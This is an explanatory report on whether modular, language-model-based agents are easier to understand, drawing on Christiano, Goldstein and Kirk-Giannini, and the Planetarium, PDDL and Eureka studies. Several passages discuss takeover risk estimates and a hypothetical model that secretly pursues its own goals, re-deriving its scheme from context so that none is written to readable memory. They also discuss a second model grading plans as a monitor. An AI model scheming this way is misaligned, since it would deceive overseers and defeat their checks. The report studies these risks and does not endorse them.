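# The opacity of learned components in modular AI agents

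## Modular agents and the claim that they are easier to understand

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. It consists of billions of numbers called weights. To continue a text, a computer uses the text and the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which can produce an essay, a computer program or a plan. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, and it works whether or not anyone understands the resulting weights.

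An agent is, roughly, a program that observes something, picks an action in pursuit of a goal and carries it out, usually repeating this many times. The word has no settled meaning. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of it on his weblog, wrote in 2026 that defining it has frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s.

In a modular agent, the designer divides the agent's work among named components that pass outputs to one another. Each component may be ordinary code or a trained model. An interface is the agreed form in which a component passes on its output, which may be text, code, a number or a vector (a list of numbers, usually with no meaning that a person could look up). The opposite design is an end-to-end system, a single network that developers train as a whole, from input to action, with few or no interfaces inside it.

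### A robot, a mug and a dishwasher

Suppose a one-armed household robot receives the instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher". The mug is on the table and the dishwasher door is shut.

The goal parser turns the instruction into a formal goal that a program can check, such as `in(mug, dishwasher) and closed(door)`. The owner never mentioned the door, so including or omitting the second condition reflects a guess about what the owner wants.

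The world model predicts the next state *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*) from the present state *s* and the action *a*. If the robot opens the door, the next state has an open door and an empty gripper. If it picks up the mug instead, its gripper is full, and it cannot open the door until it puts the mug down.

The heuristic estimates how promising a state is, which helps determine the order in which a search explores possible plans. Often the estimate is the number of steps left, *h*(*s*). Three steps remain when the door is open (pick up the mug, put it in and close the door), while five remain when the mug is in the gripper and the door is shut. A common search method adds the number of steps already taken, *g*(*s*), and explores the state with the lowest total first. Each of these states takes one step to reach, so the totals are 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 5 = 6, and the search explores the open-door state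 first.

The critic accepts, rejects or scores the plan the search finds. It might reject a plan to put a mug in the dishwasher because the mug is hand-painted and the dishwasher would strip the paint. The controller turns an accepted plan into movement by converting steps such as "pick up the mug" into a stream of motor commands for the shoulder, elbow and gripper.

Errors in these components have different effects. A poor heuristic mostly wastes time or yields a longer plan than necessary. A poor world model yields a plan that looks fine but fails when the robot carries it out in the kitchen. With a poor goal parser, the robot can do the wrong thing even when every later component works perfectly.

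If programmers wrote all five components by hand, someone could in principle trace any decision to a line of code. When a language model replaces the goal parser and a network trained on kitchen videos replaces the world model, the diagram of the agent stays the same, but no one can point the owner to a line of code that explains why the parser added the condition about the door.

### The case for agents that people can read

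In the spring of 2023, programmers began to wrap GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, in programs that let it carry out tasks. Fortune (2023) described one of these, BabyAGI, as software that turns a model that normally only outputs words into an assistant that can plan and run a campaign to grow a Twitter following. According to *On AutoGPT*, the similar program AutoGPT uses GPT-4 to generate, rank and carry out tasks, and keeps track of its work in a memory outside the model. A person can open and read such a memory.

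Some people who worried about AI found this encouraging. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano mainly argues that researchers should publish what they learn about models' abilities, partly on the grounds that agents built from language models are an unusually safe route to powerful AI. He thinks fears of AI takeover come mostly from "black-box optimization", in which developers train one large system ever harder towards a target without seeing how it gets there. He thinks "human-comprehensible decompositions with legible interfaces" make takeover much less likely, because people can more easily tell what the whole system is doing and why, and can step in at more points.

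Christiano's other reasons have less to do with reading. An agent like AutoGPT takes steps that a person would rate highly individually, so nobody has to specify a measurable target that the system could satisfy in an unwanted way. And if the surrounding program does part of the work, the agent can reach the same overall ability with a weaker model. Christiano expects a weaker model to be less prone to deceive the people who train it, particularly when the interfaces were designed by humans rather than shaped by training.

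Christiano calls the effect large but offers no measurement of it, and he says the post is not a complete or convincing argument. His claim covers only agents whose parts do jobs that people understand and are joined by interfaces that people understand. It does not extend to agents that developers optimise end to end, or to agents in which each call to the model is a meaningless step in a larger computation.

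Eric Drexler reached a similar position in *Role Architectures* (2023). He proposed that AI systems take on separate roles in proposing, evaluating, carrying out and revising plans, while people choose among the plans. He wanted researchers to concentrate on what such a system reads, writes and communicates. He also remarked that adding roles is inexpensive, since two similar ones may need only different prompts for the same model. This can make the system harder to understand, because a planner and a critic that appear to be separate components may be one network with two sets of instructions and the same blind spots.

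The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give the fullest version of the argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They use "language agent" to mean a language model plus one or more files of English sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory, and a program records the inhabitant's observations as sentences in a memory file. The language model scores these for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the same file and guides what the inhabitant does next. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day canvassing for votes, and anyone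 can read the file to find out why.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents are interpretable, but they do not claim this of the network that produces an agent's plans. They separate "personal" processes (the agent's beliefs, desires and plans) from "subpersonal" ones (the workings of the network). Nobody can follow the subpersonal processes, but nobody can follow a human being's neurons either, and people still explain one another's behaviour by reasons. The argument requires only that agents behave as though they had beliefs, not that they really have them.

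The argument relies heavily on this comparison with people, which is weaker than it looks. People trust one another's stated reasons, as far as they do, because they have long experience of how someone with such reasons later behaves. With a new language model, somebody has to gather that experience before there is the same basis for trust.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much safer language agents might be by adjusting an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities, all conditional on human-level general AI: that safe systems are much harder to build than equally able unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65), that this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (0.4), and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 0.1. In the illustration, language agents cut the first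 three probabilities to 0.04, 0.325 and 0.04, and the product falls 200-fold, to about 0.0005. Most of this reduction comes from the first two cuts, which rest on the ease of stating a goal in plain English, not on legibility. Readable memory supports only the third cut, on the ground that people could detect and disable an agent whose files showed it planning to seek power. With more modest cuts, the product is 0.019. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that these are worked examples of an assumed effect, so the 200-fold figure is weak evidence that language agents are safer.

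### Will training move the work inside the model?

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment under Christiano's post that the argument described a kind of agent people were unlikely to go on building. He wrote that AutoGPT did not work, and that he knew of hardly any task on which handing sub-problems to separate model calls worked better than one good prompt. He argued that training already rewarded models for short answers, which pushed planning inside the model. He expected developers to go further and train agents directly on long tasks in complicated, game-like environments, because that was the fastest way to make them good. He thought the resulting products would still be called language-model agents, but would have no particular reason to proceed in human-sized steps and would be hard to audit.

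For example, if the robot's language model is trained on enough kitchens, it will write the correct four-step plan straight away. The world model and the heuristic remain in the diagram, and the program may still call them, but they no longer affect the outcome. Readers also learn less from the log, although it is shorter and tidier.

Christiano replied that models already did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. He would bet that the gaps between their immediate answers, their answers after written reasoning and their answers with tools would widen, and he thought end-to-end training would add little by comparison. He predicted that even models trained end to end would keep using steps that were "superficially human-comprehensible" and tools with human interfaces. He gave about even odds that splitting a task among sub-processes that cannot see one another's context would help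 as much as written reasoning had. Another reader brought up Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its makers had removed parts of the surrounding program and found that the parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result mostly by training.

He has turned out largely right about the training itself. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which models learn by reinforcement (trial and reward) to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. But browsers and spreadsheets are human interfaces, which is what Christiano had predicted. Neither fact shows how much planning now happens without leaving a trace.

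The two men disagreed less on that question than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano accepted that, for questions of any fixed difficulty, written reasoning would become a less faithful guide as models improved, because better models can answer them in one step. A later exchange under the same post was about how far this can go. One reader argued that current networks are bad at combining even two or three facts without writing down the steps. The reply was that a model still gets most questions right when it has to answer immediately, so it needs visible reasoning only for questions near the limit of its ability. If so, a household robot's plans would become harder to follow as the robot got better at planning.

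### Does stored text mean what it says?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted their paper on the Alignment Forum, where a reader disputed the claim that an agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored beliefs and desires. The reader suggested wrapping BabyAGI's task list in a function that stores the opposite of every task and reverses the change when the task is retrieved. The agent would behave exactly as before, but every English sentence in its memory would misdescribe what it will do.

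Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that the architecture still determines what the text means. In that agent's memory, "Do not write a poem about existential risk" stands for a plan to write one. They conceded that a reader has to know the architecture, but argued that for any particular agent, anyone can use it to work out how to translate the stored sentences into their real meaning.

This works for the inverted task list, because the inversion is a few lines of code that someone who can read code can undo. It works less well for the language model that receives the task. The architecture determines which sentences go into the model's prompt, but the model's weights determine what it does with them.

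Suppose the robot's memory contains the sentence "the blue mug is fragile, load it last", and the robot's plan loads the blue mug last. The sentence may be the reason, or the network may load mugs last anyway because most of the plans in its training data did. The memory file looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to delete the sentence, or change "last" to "first", and run the planner again to find out. If the plan stays the same, the sentence had no effect on it. The experiment has to be repeated for each new trained model. The translation therefore can't be recovered from the architecture alone, because part of it lies in the weights, and so in the subpersonal processes that the argument was meant to avoid.

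Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did accept in the same exchange that their claims about safety need empirical checking. One of their testable claims is that if someone asks GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, the list will reliably match the ways GPT-4 would alter the plan in other circumstances. This may well be true of many plans, but they report no test of it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a more sinister version of the problem, in which the model inside the agent, an imaginary GPT-10, has developed its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves them. They think this unlikely. The model has not been told that its outputs drive an agent, and its weights do not change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the memory file, where people could read it. A reader on the forum pointed out two gaps in this argument.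 A prompt full of earlier attempts and the reasons they failed makes it fairly obvious that a loop is running, and the model need not store a scheme that it can work out again each time from the same context. The first gap has since widened, because a model that has spent much of its training operating a browser has had ample opportunity to learn that its outputs have effects. As a safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a second, older model grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. This second model would play the role of the robot's critic, and it would be another trained component.

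### Four things to read

Much of this disagreement comes from using "legible" to describe several different things. Legibility is how well a person can tell what a system is doing and why, and an agent can be very legible in some parts and not at all in others.

The architecture diagram shows which components the designer intended the system to have and which feeds which. For the robot, it is the drawing with five boxes. The diagram is the same for every run, so it cannot help anyone understand a particular run, and the software may not match it.

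The run record logs what the components did and passed to one another during one run. If the mug wrongly ends up in the cupboard, the owner can look up the parser's output, see `in(mug, cupboard)`, and know within a minute which component went wrong. The record does not show why the parser wrote "cupboard". It is also only as readable as the data the components exchange. If they exchange vectors, as in the architecture Yann LeCun proposed, the complete record is a long list of numbers.

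A generated artifact is a program, formal problem, reward function or proof that one model, the generator, writes and another component uses. The robot's formal goal is a small example, but a language model might also write the robot's entire world model as a program. A person can run the artifact, look for inputs on which it fails, and sometimes prove that there are none, all without access to the generator. This is harder when the artifact is long or the reader lacks the skill to understand it.

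A trained component's internal computation is what happens between its input and its output. An engineer with access to the model can print every number in that computation, but the numbers do not match up one by one with things in the world. For example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite work by Chris Olah and colleagues in which a single artificial neuron stores information about both dogs and cars.

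This division is the report's own, but it makes the positions of the writers above easier to compare. Christiano's legible interfaces and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's belief files both belong to the run record. Habryka predicts that the record will become sparser while the diagram stays the same. The inverted task list is a record that misleads anyone without an accurate diagram.

The alternative to a pipeline of components has also changed since 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted pipelines with Gato, a single network from 2022 that handled text, images and games but produced no statement of a goal or a plan, so almost any log would be an improvement on it. The likelier alternative now is a reasoning model, a single language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Given the robot's instruction, it would produce a page of English about mugs and doors. Researchers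 disagree about whether such a page reflects the computation behind the answer, but the same doubt applies to every sentence that a language model writes inside a pipeline. Producing text therefore does not by itself make a pipeline easier to understand than a reasoning model.

A modular agent can have a bottleneck between its components, which a reasoning model lacks. If the search program receives only `in(mug, cupboard)` from the goal parser, the plan cannot depend on anything the parser left out, and a person who has read the formula has read everything that passed between them. When a reasoning model writes its answer, the network can still draw on the whole instruction and its own intermediate numbers, whatever its written reasoning contains. A designer can easily remove a modular agent's bottleneck, for instance by sending the full instruction and history to every component to help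 it, and the agent's diagram would not show the change.

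## Planning problems written by a language model: the Planetarium benchmark

The bottleneck between components is narrowest when the goal parser passes its output to a classical planner. A classical planner is a search program that takes a formal description of a starting situation, a set of actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It cannot process English, so everything the user wants must be in the formal description, which a person can read line by line. If dividing an agent into components makes it easier to understand, this should be one of the cases where it helps most.

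### The domain file and the problem file

Most classical planners take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A planning problem in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file holds what stays the same from task to task: the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true, and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocks World, a standard test domain, a robot arm moves blocks around on a table. The action for placing one block on another looks like this:

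```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack `?x` on `?y`, the arm must be holding `?x`, and `?y` must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards `?x` is on `?y`, the arm is empty and `?y` is no longer clear.

The problem file describes a single task by listing the objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

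The mathematics is short. A state *s* is the set of all facts that are true at one moment. Action *a* is possible in *s* if *s* contains all of its preconditions, and the next state is

*γ*(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the facts that the action makes false and true. A plan solves the problem if it starts in the initial state and ends in any state that contains every goal fact. Facts that the goal does not mention can come out either way. The function *γ* does the same job as the household robot's world model *f*, except that a programmer wrote it and anyone can look up why the planner expects a block to be clear.

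Few people can write these files. In 2023 Bo Liu and colleagues proposed a pipeline called LLM+P, in which a person supplies the domain file, a language model turns an English description of the task into the problem file, and a classical planner solves the problem. Leaving the planning to a planner is attractive because GPT-4 got only about 35% of simple planning problems right when it wrote the plans itself, whereas a planner's plan is certain to be correct for the problem it receives.

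### A tower in the wrong order

Suppose block c sits on block a, and block b stands beside them. The user asks for a tower with a on top, b in the middle and c at the bottom, and the model writes this problem file:

```
(define (problem tower)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (arm-empty) (on c a) (on-table a)
         (on-table b) (clear b) (clear c))
  (:goal (and (on b a) (on c b))))
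```

The starting facts are right, but the model reversed the arguments of `on` in the goal. The fact `(on b a)` means that b is on a, so the file specifies a tower with c on top. The correct goal is `(and (on a b) (on b c))`.

A parser accepts the file, because its brackets balance and the domain defines every predicate it uses. The planner finds a six-step plan: take c off a, put c on the table, pick up b, stack b on a, pick up c, stack c on b. Building the correct tower also takes six steps, and the first three are the same. A plan validator, a separate program that replays a plan against the two files, would confirm that every step is legal and that the last state contains both goal facts.

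The planner cannot detect the mistake because its input does not include the user's sentence. It guarantees that the plan leads from the initial state to the goal, but the model wrote both. The bottleneck that lets a person read everything the planner receives also keeps out the user's sentence, the only text that could expose the error. If the model had made a worse mistake and written a goal that required a to be on b and b to be on a at the same time, the planner would have reported that no plan exists, and someone would have checked the file.

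### How Planetarium compares two files

Researchers used to count a generated problem file as a success if a planner could solve it. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) objected in *Planetarium* that a file can pass this test even if it has nothing to do with the user's request, and they built a benchmark that compares each file with a correct reference file.

A plain text comparison would reject correct answers, because facts can appear in any order, objects can have any names, and a goal can leave out facts that follow from the others. For example, the correct goal above describes the same tower whether or not it also lists `(on-table c)`, `(clear a)` and `(arm-empty)`.

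Zuo and colleagues therefore define two problems that share a domain file as equivalent if some one-to-one renaming *f* of the facts turns one problem into the other. The renaming must map the possible states, the initial state, the set of goal states and the actions of the first problem exactly onto those of the second. Since both problems use the same predicates, a program only has to search for a renaming of the objects, which it does in four steps.

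1. It turns each file into two graphs, one for the start and one for the goal. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and edges connect each fact to the objects it mentions. An edge's label gives the predicate and the object's position, so that `(on c a)` and `(on a c)` produce different graphs.
2. It settles the easy cases. If the files have different numbers of objects, or the start graphs do not match, the problems are not equivalent. If the start and goal graphs together already match, they are.
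3. In the remaining cases, it adds to each goal every fact that is true in all the goal states the arm could reach. For the correct tower, these are the three facts about the table, the top block and the empty arm.
4. It joins each start graph to its goal graph at the objects they share, and looks for an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of nodes that preserves every edge and label.

Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't specify which block goes where. For these, the program compares the start graphs and the goal graphs separately, so any choice of blocks passes.

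In the example, the starting position allows only one matching. Block c is the only one on another block and a is the only one with something on top, which leaves b. The two goals differ under that matching, so the program marks the file as wrong.

However, if all three blocks had started on the table, swapping the names a and c would turn the upside-down goal into the correct one. The definition would then count the two files as equivalent, even though the robot would still build the tower upside down. Zuo and colleagues prove that their program decides equivalence correctly under this definition, but the definition ignores names, which matter to a user who asks for a on top.

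The third step also limits how many domains the benchmark can cover, because someone has to work out for each one which facts follow from which. The benchmark covers Blocks World and two other domains, one in which a robot carries balls between rooms and one in which robots paint floor tiles.

### What GPT-4o got wrong in 2024

The dataset pairs 145,918 English descriptions with reference files. Some descriptions state every fact, and others summarise the facts, as in "all blocks are in a single tower". Zuo and colleagues gave each model a description and the domain file, without a worked example. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were equivalent to the reference.

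Out of every 1,000 files, then, a planner could solve 944, but only 248 described the right problem. The other 696, or 74% of the solvable files, described the wrong one, so the planner's success was not a reliable sign of a good translation.

PDDL lets a domain sort its objects into types. The Blocks World and ball-carrying domains in the benchmark don't use this feature, but the models added types anyway, probably because their training data included other versions of these domains. Zuo and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the errors to these added types, and accuracy rose considerably when they ignored types in the comparison. A file with a stray type can still describe the right tower, so the score does not mean that three in four goals were wrong. The added types do show that the model relied partly on its training data instead of the domain file it was given, which nobody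 could have learned from the architecture diagram.

Training on the task helped less than one might expect. The best model in the study, Google's Gemma 2 27B trained on Planetarium's own examples, reached 34.2%.

### Planetarium with 2026 models

These figures are now out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the older, smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 60 Planetarium problems in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Their pipeline accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain, has a valid plan and is approved by a critic, which is another call to a language model. If a check fails, the generator gets the feedback and up to two more attempts. They compare the file with the reference only afterwards, since a real user would not have a reference.

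The table gives the results without worked examples in the prompt, converted from percentages to counts. One of GPT-5.5's runs timed out.

| Generator | Accepted at first | Accepted after repair | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (60 files) | 20 | 30 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 (59 files) | 57 | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| Opus 4.7 (60 files) | 58 | 60 | 58 | 60 |

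The newer models do far better, but comparing their scores directly with GPT-4o's 24.8% would overstate the improvement. The problems in the study's Blocks World, ball-carrying and floor-tile runs average about 18 starting and goal facts, whereas nearly nine in ten of Planetarium's Blocks World problems have more than 40. The study's prompt also gives more guidance. Its problems are still not trivial, since GPT-4.1-mini scored only 18% on them at its first attempt.

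Four of GPT-5.5's files passed every check, including the critic's, but specified a different problem from the reference. This rate of hidden error is much lower than GPT-4o's, but the pipeline cannot flag the errors that remain. A person reading the run record would see 59 well-formed files and 59 valid plans, and would have to compare the files with the descriptions to find the four.

### Requests that don't fit the domain

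Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and always have a correct translation, but real requests are less tidy. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, Filuta AI, most of them written like instructions for testing a video game. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The models had to write only the goal, because an expert had written the domain and the game can supply the starting facts.

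Six models from 2025 answered between 92% and 96% of the 90 requests correctly. Forty-five of the requests had no correct translation, and the models were instructed to answer "Goal cannot be expressed" for these. Each model still wrote a formal goal for between two and four of them. The published rates work out to 33 errors across the six models, 18 of which were of this kind.

This error is telling because it is easy to miss. One tester asked for a test that would "destroy enemy's base within 30 minutes", but classical planning cannot express a time limit in minutes. If a model responds with a goal that requires only the base's destruction, the planner solves the problem without the time limit, and the tester gets a successful run of a test that nobody asked for. A refusal would be more useful. Balyo and colleagues found that an earlier version of their prompt produced many more of these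 unwarranted goals, and that examples of inexpressible requests reduced them. The rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Other requests can be expressed in PDDL but not in a goal. Suppose the user adds, "whenever you move c, move b immediately afterwards". A goal describes only the final state, so this rule has to go into the actions. Moving c could make a new fact, `b-must-move-next`, true, and every action except moving b would need a precondition that blocks it while that fact holds. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints of this and other kinds to standard problems and had models write the domain file as well. The share of correct plans often halved, and even for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by around 30%. Constraints also caused a drop when models wrote plans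 directly. However, a reader can see a broken rule in a directly written list of actions, whereas a planner given a domain file that omits the rule can report a plan that breaks it as valid.

The gap between a plausible answer and a faithful file is even wider in scheduling tasks. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks of up to 100 steps, each with a duration and a list of steps that had to come before it. The models translated the tasks into PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that handles time. On average, the files kept 10.35% of the dependencies between steps and 1.06% of the goals. The resulting total times were correct more often than the plans were.

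The total time depends on the longest chain of steps, so a file can omit much of the rest without changing the total. If a soup takes 40 minutes and a salad made at the same time takes 10, dinner takes 40 minutes whether or not the file includes the requirement to wash the lettuce before chopping it.

When the models described the same tasks for CP-SAT, a general constraint solver whose input resembles a schedule, about 94% of the plans were correct. The interface therefore affects how often the translation is faithful, and the most established formal language was the wrong choice for these tasks.

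### Ways to catch a wrong goal

Repair loops respond only to errors that their checks can detect, so a file that passes can still be wrong. Parsers and planners detect bad syntax, undeclared objects and impossible goals. When Huang and colleagues let models revise their files in response to error messages, the remaining errors were mainly in meaning. In the runs by Rosa and colleagues, repair raised the number of accepted files from GPT-5.5 from 57 to 59, but the number equivalent to the reference stayed at 55. Both files that Opus 4.7 repaired became equivalent to the reference. With GPT-4.1-mini, at least 14 of the 30 files accepted after repair were not equivalent.

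The critic, another language model, is the only check in that pipeline that compares the file with the user's words. In the main experiments it was GPT-4.1-mini again, with different instructions. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. It had accepted three files that misrepresented the task, including one that left out a request to minimise how often a rover recharges. It had also rejected eight faithful files, one of them because it treated a crate being "clear" and resting on another crate as a contradiction, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top. The sample is small, and stronger critics may do better, but this one performed barely better than chance.

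**Back-translation** turns the formal goal back into English so that the user can confirm it. None of these studies tests it, and Rosa and colleagues list explaining the file to the user as future work. It should help with dropped conditions, such as the 30-minute limit, if the user notices what is missing. But if a language model does the translation, it can repeat its original mistake in reverse, so that the English matches the request even though the formal goal is wrong. For example, a model that misreads `(on c b)` as "b is on c" will write the wrong goal for the tower, then misread that goal in the same way and report that a is on top, as the user requested.

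A fixed template that renders `(on x y)` as "x is on y" would not do this. AutoPlanBench, a collection of planning problems that Rosa and colleagues also used, already uses templates to turn PDDL files into English descriptions. Someone has to check the templates once per domain, and the English is stilted, but "c is on b, b is on a" would be enough for the user to catch the error. This seems the easiest remedy to add, and it needs no second model.

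**Test plans** check the outcome instead of the PDDL file. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write both the domain and the problem file for 106 tasks, then ran each resulting plan in a separate simulator that already contained the correct rules and goal. In one configuration, before the model finished, a second call to it checked the plan against the English description without seeing the PDDL. With this review, 9 of the 106 tasks ended with a plan that the planner accepted as valid but that failed in the simulator, compared with 28 without it.

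Most of the benefit came from a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, where the generated domains often allowed the arm to pull a ring out from under another. On the Towers of Hanoi, the version without the reviewer did slightly better, though a single run of each version is not enough to show that the reviewer hurt performance. The result suggests that models can find some mistakes more easily in a plan than in a file. A person might also notice that the last step of the six-step plan above puts c on top of the tower, but some plans in the study ran to 557 steps and would be much harder to check by eye.

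The simulator is a much more reliable check than the reviewer because it does not depend on a model's reading of the task. However, Laule and colleagues did use another model call to convert each plan into the simulator's format. When they tested this step on plans from correct files, 98.1% succeeded. The larger difficulty is that someone must already have written the correct rules and goal, which is possible in a benchmark but mostly not in a kitchen.

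A successful run also tests only the actions that the plan uses. Suppose a model omits the rule that the arm can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A plan that never picks up a covered block will still work, and the flaw will stay in the domain file until a later task exposes it. Huang and colleagues concede that their own measure has a related problem, because a correct plan can come from a file that misstates the constraint. They inspected 20 samples, found no such case and called the rate negligible. This is only partly reassuring, because if one file in ten had this fault, a random sample of 20 would still contain no faulty files about one time in eight.

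The other methods try to replace **expert review**. Balyo and colleagues used it to score their experiment, having a PDDL expert judge each formal goal for an expressible request if the goal did not exactly match a reference answer. A reviewer who knows both the language and the request can catch reversed arguments, missing conditions and goals that should have been refusals, without involving another model. The reviewer cannot learn from the file why the model made a mistake, or whether it will repeat it on the next request.

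Review is also much easier when the model writes only the goal. An expert can read two or three goal facts in a few seconds and can trust a domain file that has been used in hundreds of earlier tasks. If the model writes the domain too, the expert has to check every action's preconditions and effects, which offsets some of the work saved by using a language model.

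## Reward functions written by a language model: Eureka

A reward function, like a planner's goal, is a short formal text that a language model can write, but it does not guarantee any particular behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that chooses the actions is the policy, usually a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. The simplest reward function gives a reward only when the task is complete. But a robot hand that moves its joints at random may never spin a pen, and so may never receive a reward to learn from. Engineers therefore add shaping terms, which reward partial progress such as bringing the fingertips closer to the pen. In a 2023 survey by Serena Booth and colleagues,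 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible.

### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, handed the guesswork to GPT-4. Their system trains simulated robots. It needs a description of the task, the simulator's code and a fitness score, which measures how well a trained policy does the task. For a running humanoid, the fitness score is its forward progress. The system then works in a loop:

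1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe, such as the positions of its fingertips, and adds it to GPT-4's prompt.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs. Each must return the total reward and the separate value of every term.
3. A training algorithm trains one policy on each program that runs, and the simulator computes the policy's fitness.
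4. The system returns the best program to GPT-4, along with statistics showing how each term and the fitness score changed during training. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, so Eureka could try up to 400 programs before selecting one.

The training statistics contain information that is missing from the reward code. In one humanoid search, GPT-4 wrote a reward that summed a speed term and an upright-posture term. The two terms look equally important in the code, but during training the speed term climbed to about 204 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4's next version rescaled both, so that the same speed and posture would contribute roughly 3 and 1, and added a penalty for energy use. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues withheld the figures for individual terms and returned only the fitness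 score, performance on one of their two sets of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

### Results in 2023

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac tasks, which include balancing a pole and opening a cabinet, and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, in which two robot hands throw, stack or pour things. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated hand in two stages to spin a pen for many turns in a row, which they believe nobody had done before.

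The comparison is biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness score that decided the comparison, while there was only one human reward per task.

The Eureka paper also tests an earlier system, Language to Rewards, in which the model can only call reward functions from a fixed list that people prepared. One of its humanoid rewards has three lines, which set a torso height, a speed and a direction. It is easy to read, but the policy trained on it did no better than one trained on the fitness score alone. Eureka's free-form programs performed much better on the difficult tasks but are harder to understand.

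### Rewards that differ from the human ones

To find out whether GPT-4 had merely rewritten familiar reward functions, Ma and colleagues recorded every step of a training run that used a Eureka reward, calculated the Eureka reward and the human reward for each step, and computed the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the rewards rise and fall together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

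They then plotted each reward's correlation against its performance, measured by

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each word stands for the fitness of a policy trained on that reward, and "sparse" is the fitness score used directly as a reward. A result of 1 matches the human reward. Most of the points combine a weak correlation with better performance than the human reward. The correlation also tends to be lower on harder tasks, perhaps because human rewards for these tasks leave more room for improvement. A few rewards correlate negatively with the human ones and still perform much better, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that Eureka can find design principles that "may run counter to human intuition".

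Two reward functions can be weakly correlated and still teach the same behaviour. For example, one function might give a reward once, when a drawer is open, while another gives a reward for every centimetre of progress towards opening it. Both can produce the same behaviour, although they rarely give rewards at the same time.

The two negatively correlated programs that Ma and colleagues print are very different. One, which trains a robot arm to open a drawer, has a correlation of −0.30 and scores 11.98 on the performance measure. Its main term is *e*^(20*x*), where *x* is how far the drawer is open. This term equals 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,400 at 0.39, the opening that counts as success, while neither of the two terms for the gripper's position exceeds 1. The program is not particularly counterintuitive, since a reader can see that it rewards little besides opening the drawer.

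The other program trains a hand to turn an object to a target orientation. It has a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45. One term is meant to reward fingertips for being close to the object, but the code gives any fingertip more than 0.1 away the maximum value. A separate penalty of 0.5 only partly offsets this. When the rotation term is 1, moving all five fingertips from 0.09 to 0.11 away from the object raises the reward from 0.41 to 0.50.

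This looks more like a mistake than a design principle, but the hand trained with it outperformed the one trained on the human reward. The program doesn't show why, so the reason must lie in the simulator's physics and in what the policy happened to learn.

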